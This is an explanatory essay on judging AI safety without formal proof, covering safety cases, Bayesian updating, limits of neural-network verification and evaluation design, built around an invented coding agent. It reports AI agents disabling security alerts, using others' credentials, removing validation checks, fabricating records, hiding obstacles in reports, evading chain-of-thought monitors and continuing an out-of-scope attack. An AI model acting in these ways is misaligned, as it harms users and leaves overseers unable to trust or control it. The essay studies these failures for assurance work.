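# Judging the safety of AI systems without formal proof: combining evaluations, interpretability and checks against past failures

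## What informal verification is and how to state the claim it tests

Informal verification means judging whether an AI system meets a stated safety claim using evidence that falls short of mathematical proof. These systems are mostly large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of text, and agents, which are language models with tools for running code, editing files or sending messages. Nobody specifies in advance what such a model will do on every input, and proofs about its behaviour are mostly out of reach. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says in a post on measuring alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend) that it cannot test a model in every possible environment, so it uses evaluations and observations in more constrained settings as proxies. Evaluators then have to judge how strongly those proxies support the safety claim.

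"Informal verification" is not a settled term, and few of the people who do this work would use it. Most speak of assurance, alignment assessments or safety cases. A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and describes a safety review between each stage of a model's life and the next, from research to use by employees to release.

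Writers in many fields use "verification", "validation" and "evaluation" interchangeably and not always consistently, according to *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, a guide for people who build one kind of probability model. In software engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification was the right one. *Verification, Evaluation, and Validation*, which covers augmented-reality systems for medicine, also uses "verification" for checking a system against its requirements, with an observer recording whether it fulfils each one, yes or no. But it uses "validation" differently, to mean the soundness of the experiments.

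The distinction between verification and validation matters because a system can pass one and fail the other. OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too. Suppose the specification's only rule had been that the agent must obey users' instructions about messages. The agent arguably obeyed, and a test suite that scored obedience might well have passed it. The fault would then lie in the specification, and only validation could find it. If the specification also prohibited switching off security controls without explicit permission, the same act would be a verification failure that a test could catch.

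### Three kinds of evidence

An evaluation is a set of tasks or probing sessions in which testers observe and score a model's behaviour. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models as coding agents, they showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not asked for. Absolute rates remained low, according to the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model.

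Interpretability covers methods that examine a model's internal computations rather than only its outputs. OpenAI runs small detectors, which it calls activation classifiers, that read the numbers a network computes while it works. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), these detectors inspect the model's activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. This is a fairly modest form of interpretability, because a detector can pick up a pattern of activity that tends to accompany trouble even if its builders cannot explain why the model computes that pattern.

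A past-failure check tests whether a previously observed failure, or a close variant of it, recurs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model trained for long-running tasks and saw failures that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and later restored limited access.

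In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence differently, into seven families that include expert judgement, formal methods and data from live operation, and they expect the families to overlap. The three kinds of evidence here also overlap. A past-failure check is usually an evaluation whose tasks come from past failures. Records of live use contribute to all three kinds by supplying realistic tasks for evaluations, examples for training detectors, and the failures themselves.

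### Writing a claim that evidence could contradict

A testable safety claim names the version of the system, the deployment, the harm, the rate and the period. "The model is safe" cannot be tested because it does not specify which model, who is using it or with access to what. It also sets no threshold, so people can dismiss any failure as minor or treat it as decisive, depending on their view of the model. "Absolute rates remain low" is better because it is about frequency, but it still does not specify what rate would make it false.

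An invented example will carry the calculations, and all its numbers are illustrative. A company is about to release a coding agent that will do 100,000 tasks a year. Reviewers worry that it will take harmful unauthorised actions, such as deleting a customer's data. If the agent is unsafe, it does this in 1 task in 1,000, or about 100 times a year. If it is acceptable, it does so in 1 task in 10,000, or about 10 times a year. Before seeing any new evidence the reviewers put the probability that it is unsafe at 20%. The claim they set out to test reads:

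> Version 1 of the coding agent, working in customers' code repositories with the tools and permissions in the release plan, takes a harmful unauthorised action at a rate of no more than 1 task in 10,000 during its first year of 100,000 tasks.

An acceptable agent in this example still does harm, and whether ten harmful actions a year is tolerable is a question of validation that no test of the agent can answer. The example uses only two failure rates, which are enough to show the reasoning. A real agent's rate might fall between them, at 1 in 3,000 tasks for instance, and a fuller treatment would spread the probability over all possible rates. The claim is also about the underlying rate, which can differ from the rate observed in a given year. If failures are independent, an agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will still have 15 or more failures in about one year out of twelve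 by chance.

The claim should name the model version because successive versions can behave differently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A claim about honest reporting that held for GPT-6 Astra would therefore need new evidence for its successors. The problem is worse for a company that builds its agent on somebody else's model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, so the company may no longer be using the configuration that reviewers approved.

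A model that is harmless in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) can be dangerous in a deployment where it has a customer's passwords. Evidence from one setting also applies only imperfectly to another. OpenAI says that the internal use it monitors reflects how its researchers work, and that its findings may not generalise to other deployments.

Harm is probably the hardest part of the claim to define, because two graders who read the same record have to reach the same verdict. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI looked for unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access in realistic browsing and office settings. These categories cover typical cases fairly clearly but leave borderline ones uncertain. The company's auditing agents, AI systems that search for misbehaviour in other models, have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks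 that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Fabricating the records is easy to classify as harm. Removing a validation check is harder to classify, since a programmer might have approved it if asked. The reviewers of the coding agent need to decide how to grade such cases before they see results, or they will be tempted to decide in the agent's favour afterwards.

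A rate gives the claim a threshold, which a measure of improvement cannot do. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, summarizes an OpenAI test for unwanted deletion of data. Incidents had fallen by about two-thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex, and the user could recover the data about half the time. That is real progress, but thezvi still concluded that users could not stop worrying. A fall of two-thirds could take the invented agent's rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000, still well above the threshold in its claim.

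Finally, the period determines how much exposure the claim covers. It also sets a date after which someone has to reassess the claim, because by then customers may be giving the agent longer jobs than anyone tested.

Broad worries often need splitting before they can take this form. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Apollo calls this subversion. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo divided the question into four claims:

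- training did not give models an incentive to subvert;
- strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims are much better than "the models are loyal", because each can be checked against a different body of evidence (training records, test results, usage logs and the monitors). But in the summary form that Apollo announced, they include no rates, and they are less independent than they look. Undetected attempts and no attempts look the same in a usage log, so the claim about internal use is only as reliable as the claim about detectability. There is already some reason to doubt the detectability claim. OpenAI reported that models of the Astra class could evade the monitors that read their chain of thought, the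 working text a model writes before it answers. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the models to evade, so it shows that they can, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

Once the claim about the coding agent is written, the next step is to list the ways it could be false and the evidence that would reveal each one.

| How the claim could be false | Evidence that bears on it |
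|---|---|
| Harmful actions on ordinary tasks are more frequent than 1 in 10,000 | Evaluations on tasks that resemble customers' work, with a count of failures |
| Harmful actions cluster in conditions that the standard tests leave out, such as very long sessions | Auditing agents that vary the conditions; records of live use |
| The agent recognises tests and behaves better in them | Comparison of behaviour in tests and in live use; interpretability |
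| Developers trained the agent until it passed these particular tests | Training records; new tests that played no part in training |
| The fix for an earlier failure covers only the exact case that prompted it | Past-failure checks that include close variants |
| Harmful actions occur and the graders or monitors miss them | Deliberately planted failures, to measure how many the monitors catch |
| The released agent differs from the tested one | Comparison of versions, tools and permissions; repeat tests after a change |

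Writing the list before collecting the evidence helps because a team that starts from the tests it already has tends to produce a lot of evidence for the top row and very little for the others. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* likewise says that, for hospital technology, the evidence that is available or already planned may not be the right combination, so the team has to look for gaps and make someone responsible for each one.

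### How a safety case joins the claim to the evidence

Safety cases came to AI from older industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and the practice later spread to petrochemicals, railways, the military and health care. A safety case usually argues about risk, so the developer has to show that it has understood the relevant hazards and dealt with them sufficiently. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this with the compliance approach, where meeting a technical standard is enough. The difference matters a lot for AI because there are still few standards for a developer to meet.

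*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A common way to lay out its inner structure uses claims, evidence and arguments. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. They define an argument as the rule that links the evidence to the claim, often through smaller claims.

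People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For the coding agent, the evidence might be a batch of test tasks with no harmful action in it, while the claim covers a year of customers' work. Somebody has to defend several steps between the two: the test tasks resemble the real ones closely enough, the graders would have noticed a harmful action, the agent did not treat the tests as tests, and the tested version is the released one. Each step is a smaller claim with its own evidence, and each addresses a row of the table above. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in published work. In a template from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence suffices. Engineers who work closely with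 a system are prone to this omission because the missing inference seems obvious to them. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, on how writing the steps down exposes unstated assumptions, which outsiders can then challenge.

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the older method's name but little of its substance. They argue that in aerospace, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made at every stage of its development, and testing is only one step. AI developers tend to start assessing safety when the model is finished, and to conclude that it is safe to deploy because they could not find problems. Feakins and colleagues think this would be unacceptable in any other safety-critical industry.

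Lee and colleagues make a point that could answer this criticism, although they offer it as a reason for new methods and not as a defence of current practice. The classical safety case assumed that engineers design a system to a precise specification, that the same input gives the same output, and that analysts can list the hazards in advance. Developers of large models discover what a model can do after they have trained it, so they have fewer design decisions to point to and must rely more on testing. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a developer still chooses the training data, the rewards, the permissions and the monitors, and a safety case can give reasons for those choices. OpenAI's staged reviews are a step in that direction. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company's description of safety cases as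 "an aspirational north star", hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A more basic objection is that writing a safety case harms the writer's judgement. Feakins and colleagues attribute this objection to Greenblatt, a critic from within AI alignment research, who would have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, and safety engineers call the rubber-stamp documents that can result "paper safety". The list of ways the claim could be false is a partial defence, provided that someone with no stake in the release can add rows to it.

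### Updating the odds

A safety case sets out why the evidence supports the claim, but not how strongly. To work that out, the reviewers need a rule for updating their probabilities. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The coding agent has a 20% probability of being unsafe and an 80% probability of being acceptable, so the odds that it is unsafe are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. These are the prior odds, meaning the odds before the new evidence.

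The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if the system is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the system is acceptable. A ratio below 1 favours safety and a ratio above 1 favours danger. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

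Medicine has long used this rule to interpret diagnostic tests. A test's likelihood ratios are calculated from its detection rate, which is the share of truly flawed systems it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable systems it flags. *Bayes at the Bedside* explains, in medical terms, that the ratio for a positive result is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For a clean result, in which the test finds no failure, the ratio is (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate). The test in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* has a ratio of 10.3 when positive and 0.3 when negative. Suppose the reviewers had a safety test with these ratios and it found no failure in the coding agent. The odds that the agent is unsafe would fall to 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, a probability of about 7%. If the test instead flagged the agent, the odds would rise to 0.25 × 10.3,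 or roughly 2.6, a probability of about 72%.

Bayes' rule shows why some impressive results are weak evidence. The Alignment Forum writer nostalgebraist looked at a system card in which the developer ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to steer the training. He suspected an unstated stopping rule, which was to keep training until enough of the tests passed. Any model released under such a rule would have passed enough tests, whether or not it was safe. An unsafe model would then pass almost as often as an acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and even a long list of passes would barely change the prior odds.

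When reviewers multiply in the ratio for each new result, that ratio has to take account of the results already counted, because several results can be wrong for the same reason.

The rule also suggests who should supply each number. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* advises forensic experts, who face a similar problem in court, to give only the likelihood ratio. The prior odds depend on everything outside the expert's own observations, so both the prior and the posterior odds are outside the expert's competence. Similarly, a team that tests the coding agent can report how strongly its result favours one hypothesis over the other, and leave the prior to whoever decides on the release. A reviewer who began at 50% instead of 20% would have prior odds of 1 and, after the same clean result with its ratio of 0.3, would still think the agent about 23% likely to be unsafe.

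## Which safety claims can be proved and which cannot

Engineers can settle some questions about an AI system by proof. It makes sense to identify these before spending effort on weaker evidence, because reviewers need to estimate probabilities only for questions that nobody can settle with certainty.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. It needs a specification that states exactly what must always or never happen, a mathematical model of the system, and a proof that the model meets the specification on every allowed input. Because the proof is about the model, the real system can still fail, even if the proof is correct, when it does something the model leaves out.

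### A proof about a very small network

Suppose a network takes one number x between 0 and 1, computes h = max(0, 2x − 1), and outputs y = 3 − h. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is called a ReLU, and large networks can contain millions of them. The specification requires y to be at least 2 for every allowed x.

A tester could try a million values of x and still leave infinitely many untried. The method of interval bounds instead pushes the whole range through the network, one step at a time:

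- x lies in [0, 1], so 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1];
- the ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so h lies in [0, 1];
- y is 3 − h, so y lies in [2, 3].

So y is always at least 2, and three lines of arithmetic have covered every input.

Interval bounds can also fail to prove true claims. If we add a second output, z = h + y, then z is always 3, because y = 3 − h. But the method doesn't track how y depends on h. It adds their intervals, [0, 1] and [2, 3], to get [2, 4], which is too wide to prove that z never exceeds 3.5.

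Splitting the inputs into pieces fixes this. When x is between 0 and 0.5, h is 0 and z is 3. Between 0.5 and 0.75, h is at most 0.5 and y is at most 3, so z is at most 3.5. Between 0.75 and 1, h is at most 1 and y is at most 2.5, so z is again at most 3.5, which completes the proof. Researchers call this method branch and bound, but a large network may need an enormous number of pieces.

### What current tools can verify

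Verification tools for neural networks compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. A tool scored on a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample (an input that violates it) within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a method related to interval bounds but more precise. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

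Verification tools do best on small networks with clear specifications. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes in five numbers and chooses among five pieces of advice. When researchers first checked these networks, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

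The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties. Each property covered only small changes to the pixels of one picture, and in some cases only a single pixel could change, so the proofs don't show how the network classifies any other picture.

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are much harder to verify. The competition included two image transformers, which their designers deliberately kept small, at 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The winner settled 123 of the 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had already removed most of the problems that had a counterexample, so this set would hardly expose a tool that answered "proved" regardless of the truth. On other problems, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. A language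 model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is more than 10,000 times the size of these transformers.

In one set of problems, a language model turned sentences into lists of numbers, and a small network of about 4,000 parameters classified the lists. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and drew a box around the resulting points. The tools had to prove that the small network gave every point in the box the same, correct label, or find a counterexample. The winning tool settled all 1,080 problems, but it found proofs for only 418 and counterexamples for the other 662. The proofs did not cover the language model itself or any paraphrase that fell outside the box.

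Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT came fourth overall, although the organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Even the winner had one such answer. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. A tool's proof is therefore very strong evidence, but a careful reviewer would still want a second tool to agree.

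### Why nobody can prove that an agent is harmless

The biggest problem is that nobody has formally defined "harmful". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, found no single definition of safety among its participants. Their examples ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit, which is easy to formalise, to "bad things do not happen", which is not. They agreed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot spilling water in a laboratory is less of a problem than one spilling it in the home of someone who needs care.

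The invented coding agent has the same difficulty. Deleting files is a normal part of programming, and whether a deletion is harmful depends on whether the customer still needed the file, whether a backup exists and what the customer meant by "clean this up". It would be easy to prove things about a specification that prohibited all deletion, but the agent would be much less useful.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, shows that even narrow targets depend on judgement. Researchers trying to remove gender bias from a language system made a reasonable judgement when they deleted the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Großmann also warns against defining the target as "what the user intended", because people can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended once it has happened. This is another reason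 to set the target beforehand, just as courts in negligence cases judge an action by what people could have known at the time.

Even with a perfect definition of harm, a proof of safety would need a model of the world in which the harm occurs. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise how two proteins bind. On current knowledge, the work is harmless. If a new pathogen that relies on a similar interaction then appears, the same work could help someone cause harm. No earlier proof could have accounted for the pathogen, because nobody knew about it.

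Software has this problem too. Suppose the coding agent sends a customer's database a series of ordinary queries that trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, a proof would need an exact model of the database program and of every other program the agent might reach. Engineers can often prove that a program behaves as they want, but proving that it will not cause failures elsewhere is far harder because they must first describe everything it might affect.

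The last obstacle is computing time. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations to consider, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. As Großmann recounts, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In the worst cases, every known method for solving such problems becomes impractically slow as the network grows, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists. For one simplified type of transformer, the worst case is even harder.

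Worst-case estimates can overstate how long verification takes, though. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and three tools analyzed all of them in minutes. Computing time is a serious obstacle for large networks, but faster methods keep reducing it. These methods don't supply the missing definition of harm or the missing model of the world.

### A verifier cannot have everything

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, turns the worries about cost and coverage into an impossibility result. It concerns three properties that one would like a verification procedure to have:

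- soundness: it never certifies an unsafe system;
- completeness: it never rejects a safe one;
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

According to the result, a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. For example, a procedure that certifies every system is complete and very fast, but useless because it also certifies unsafe systems.

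The result assumes that the procedure has to work for a very expressive class of systems, including ReLU networks of any depth and width. It also assumes that safety depends on behaviour over all possible inputs, so that for any finite set of tests there are a safe system and an unsafe one that behave identically on all of them.

Agarwal argues that a sound and complete procedure would have to solve an NP-hard problem, so it cannot be tractable unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal argues that the problem is undecidable, so no procedure gets every case right, however long it runs. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger claim does not strictly apply to deployed language models, since they have limited memory and precision.

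The second argument is that a tester with finite evidence can have to reject safe systems to be sure of never accepting an unsafe one. Take a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input x, a number between 0 and 1, is above some threshold. Call it safe if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so the threshold must be no higher than 0.05. A classifier with threshold 0.04 is safe and one with threshold 0.06 is unsafe, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no inputs in that gap sees identical behaviour, and so must reject both to be sound. Agarwal shows that with n tests, the boundary between safe and unsafe can always fall where the tester wrongly rejects a stretch of safe thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. For nine tests, that is 5% of the range.

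This second argument assumes that the verifier can only feed in inputs and observe outputs, but Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the whole system. Anyone who has the whole classifier can read the threshold and see whether it is above 0.05. Interval bounds similarly cover infinitely many inputs because they use the network's formula. The argument therefore shows a limit of testing, which the next section covers, but not of proof.

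The impossibility result holds despite this objection, because it depends only on the argument that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable. But it concerns a single procedure that must handle every network in a huge class, including those hardest to verify. A developer needs a certificate for only one network, and can choose which network to build.

Developers can still prove many safety properties. They can restrict the inputs, for example by proving a property only for file paths of up to 200 characters and having the system refuse longer ones. They can also use a cautious procedure that rejects some safe systems. This is often practical, because a team whose safe design fails the check can simplify the design and try again.

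Agarwal also ran an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained so that its output would be at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and were inconclusive at 64% and beyond. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theory, but it illustrates the cautious option better than the impossibility. Interval bounds are loose, as the example of z showed, and branch and bound would very probably settle a network this small. The real limit on restricted proofs is the difficulty of ensuring that the restricted set contains every input the system will receive in use. Agarwal mentions in passing that this is harder than carrying out the proof.

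*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the system next changes itself. Melo and colleagues had argued in 2025 that developers could avoid undecidability by building only systems that are finite and certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but replies that this gives no guarantee about what the system later becomes.

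This is less of a problem for the coding agent because version 1 does not rewrite itself, and its reviewers can repeat a proof for version 2. A self-modifying system could also accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this gives up some generality, but many developers would probably accept that.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers therefore conclude that developers should stop trying to verify systems that weren't designed to be proved safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for designing AI systems, and the hardware and software around them, so that their safety can be proved. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a general scheme with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;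 a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute guarantee.

Andrew Dickson responded in 2024 that strong proofs about the physical world will not be available. They would need complete rules for how the relevant part of the world behaves and detailed data about its current state. Biology, for example, has nothing like a complete set of rules. He argued that engineers would at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at Anthropic who also develops software-testing tools, likewise doubts that proofs will cover the real-world harms people worry about.

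Omohundro answers the objection from undecidability well by pointing out that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software when they can design software for verification. The same answer works against much of Agarwal's result. Omohundro is less convincing about the physical world. He points out that physical laws cover everyday matter and that each branch of engineering has formal models. But those models are approximations for particular purposes, and engineers correct them with measurements and add safety margins because they know the models leave things out. A certificate based on such a model is only as reliable as the approximation, and it is hard to see what the equivalent model would be for a customer's reaction to bad advice.

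The two sides disagree less once it is clear what each wants to prove. Omohundro has described his aim as securing infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, with software that has no security holes, encryption that does not leak its keys and hardware that resists tampering. He does not claim that anyone could prove that a brain-like network will always act safely. Dickson's objections are much weaker against this narrower aim, since a program that stores keys has a clear specification and runs in a fairly simple environment. But secure infrastructure does not prevent other harms. An agent can do damage without breaking into anything, for example by writing faulty code that its customer reads, approves and installs.

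Designing AI systems to be easier to prove things about has also made them perform worse so far. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. On a standard set of small pictures, one of them got 83.5% right, and a verifier could guarantee the right answer for 66% under very slight changes to the pixels. For a similar network and changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of these pictures right.

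In 2026 AI systems became much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, which helps supporters of guaranteed safety answer the objection that proofs take too much work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. If AI systems can do most of that work, developers can verify far more ordinary software. They don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because a small, well-understood program can check each step.

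Ladner and colleagues report that two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344, and unlike the winner it gave no answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. So AI systems can already help to build verification tools as well as proofs. Still, a good competition record is only test evidence about the tool. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that an independent program can check.

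Better theorem proving does not define "harmful" or supply a model of the customer's business. It may even make specifications riskier, because an AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can produce a valid proof of a worthless statement, such as a rule that prohibits only requests no one could ever send. A person has to read the specification and decide whether it captures what matters. As proofs become easier to produce, this review will probably become the slowest and most error-prone part of the work.

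### Between testing and proof

Several methods give something weaker than proof but more rigorous than a list of test results. The most developed are probabilistic guarantees, which two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, can produce using conformal prediction. The user runs the network on a sample of inputs, records how far each output falls from a predicted value, and finds a distance that, say, 99% of the outputs stay within. With a small correction for sample size, the output for a new input drawn in the same way will stay within that distance with a probability of at least 99%. NNV's developers say this scales better to large networks than their other methods. The guarantee no longer applies if customers' tasks differ from the sample, or if somebody deliberately searches for an input that causes trouble.

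The Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, is trying to develop heuristic arguments, which use a network's internal structure to estimate how often it will do something, without requiring certainty. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a network misbehaves only when two internal conditions occur together, and each occurs on 1 input in 1,000. The starting estimate is that it misbehaves on 1 input in 1,000,000. If a researcher then notices that the same kind of input triggers both conditions, the estimate has to rise, perhaps as far as 1 in 1,000. So, unlike a correct proof, a heuristic estimate can be overturned by a new argument.

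Heuristic arguments could help estimate the probability of failures too rare for any test to catch. The evidence so far comes from small models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often transformers of up to four layers would produce particular rare words. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than simple random sampling but worse than importance sampling, in which researchers mainly sample inputs likely to produce the word and then correct for that bias. These results are promising, but nobody can yet use heuristic arguments to estimate a frontier model's chance of causing harm.

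Interpretability can make proofs shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Running a model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but four numbers with 64 possible values each make almost 17 million lists. A researcher who understands how the network finds the largest number can cover many lists with one argument. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and checked how well they carried over to 151 separately trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate understanding gave tighter guarantees.

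Their work also showed why such proofs are hard to scale up. An explanation of a network is never exact, and a proof must allow for all the small errors pushing in the worst direction at once. In a large network, those worst cases add up until the guarantee is worthless. A heuristic argument would instead assume that most of the errors cancel out, which is usually true, but a proof can't rely on it.

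### What to prove about the coding agent

The reviewers of the coding agent can still use proof if they apply it to the sandbox rather than the agent. Großmann mentions restricting an agent to approved actions as one of the narrow targets that people can specify explicitly. The sandbox's access rules are ordinary code, for which there are established verification tools. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition among these tools.

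The specification could include a rule that the sandbox must refuse every request that would change a file outside the customer's repository. The model consists of the code that decides which requests to allow and a description of how the operating system handles files. A solver searches for a request that the code allows but the specification prohibits. If it proves that there is none, the rule holds for every request the agent could make.

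This proof makes no assumption about the agent, so it holds whether the agent is acceptable or unsafe, and whether or not it recognises that someone is testing it. It also holds if the supplier updates the underlying model without notice, as long as the access rules stay the same. This independence from the agent matters because an agent can knowingly exceed its limits. Großmann describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same.

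For the coding agent, the division of work might look like this:

| Claim | How to support it |
|---|---|
| No request can change a file outside the repository | Proof about the access rules |
| No request can reach a server that is not on the approved list | Proof about the access rules |
| The sandbox refuses any deletion without a recorded approval | Proof about the access rules |
| The description of the operating system matches the real one | Tests and inspection |
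| The agent describes a deletion honestly when it asks for approval | Evidence about conduct |
| Harmful unauthorised actions occur in no more than 1 task in 10,000 | Evidence about conduct |

Proofs about sandboxes tend to go wrong in the fourth row. A file inside the repository can be a link to a file outside it, and if the proof's model of the operating system leaves out links, the proof misses this way out of the sandbox. Credentials are another weak point, because a rule that admits anyone with a valid password would not stop an agent from using someone else's password, as some of OpenAI's models did.

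Proof also cannot rule out harm that the rules permit. The agent needs to edit files in the repository to do its job, so it can overwrite a week of a customer's work without breaking any of the three proved rules. The claim about 1 task in 10,000 already assumes the tools and permissions in the release plan, so the proofs give the reviewers no reason to lower their 20% probability that the agent is unsafe. To lower it, they would need evidence about how the agent behaves with those permissions.

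## Running evaluations and working out what a clean result shows

The most direct way to learn how the coding agent behaves with its planned permissions is to give it tasks and watch what it does. Before running anything, the reviewers have to decide where the tasks come from, what counts as one trial, what counts as a failure and how many trials to run. These choices largely determine how much a clean result will show, and the reviewers can work out much of that in advance.

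### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's account of December 2026 describes three approaches: fixed tests, observation of models at work, and adaptive probing by auditing agents.

A fixed test set uses the same tasks and grading criteria for every model, which makes it good for comparing versions and noticing when a known problem has come back. OpenAI's sets, for example, check whether agents get around an explicit refusal, hide obstacles from the user or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. But a fixed set covers only the failures somebody has already thought of. It also becomes less useful over time, because newer models are better at spotting invented data and obstacles that look like part of a test.

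Observation uses real work, so nobody has to invent the tasks. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour as training proceeds, and it monitors the models its own staff use. But users and tasks keep changing, so a fall in failures from one model to the next may only mean that the work got easier. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, reviewers can't see what the model would have done next. At 100,000 tasks a year, the coding agent's customers would supply 3,000 tasks in only 11 days. If the agent is unsafe, though, about three of those tasks would end in real harm, so the reviewers want some evidence before release.

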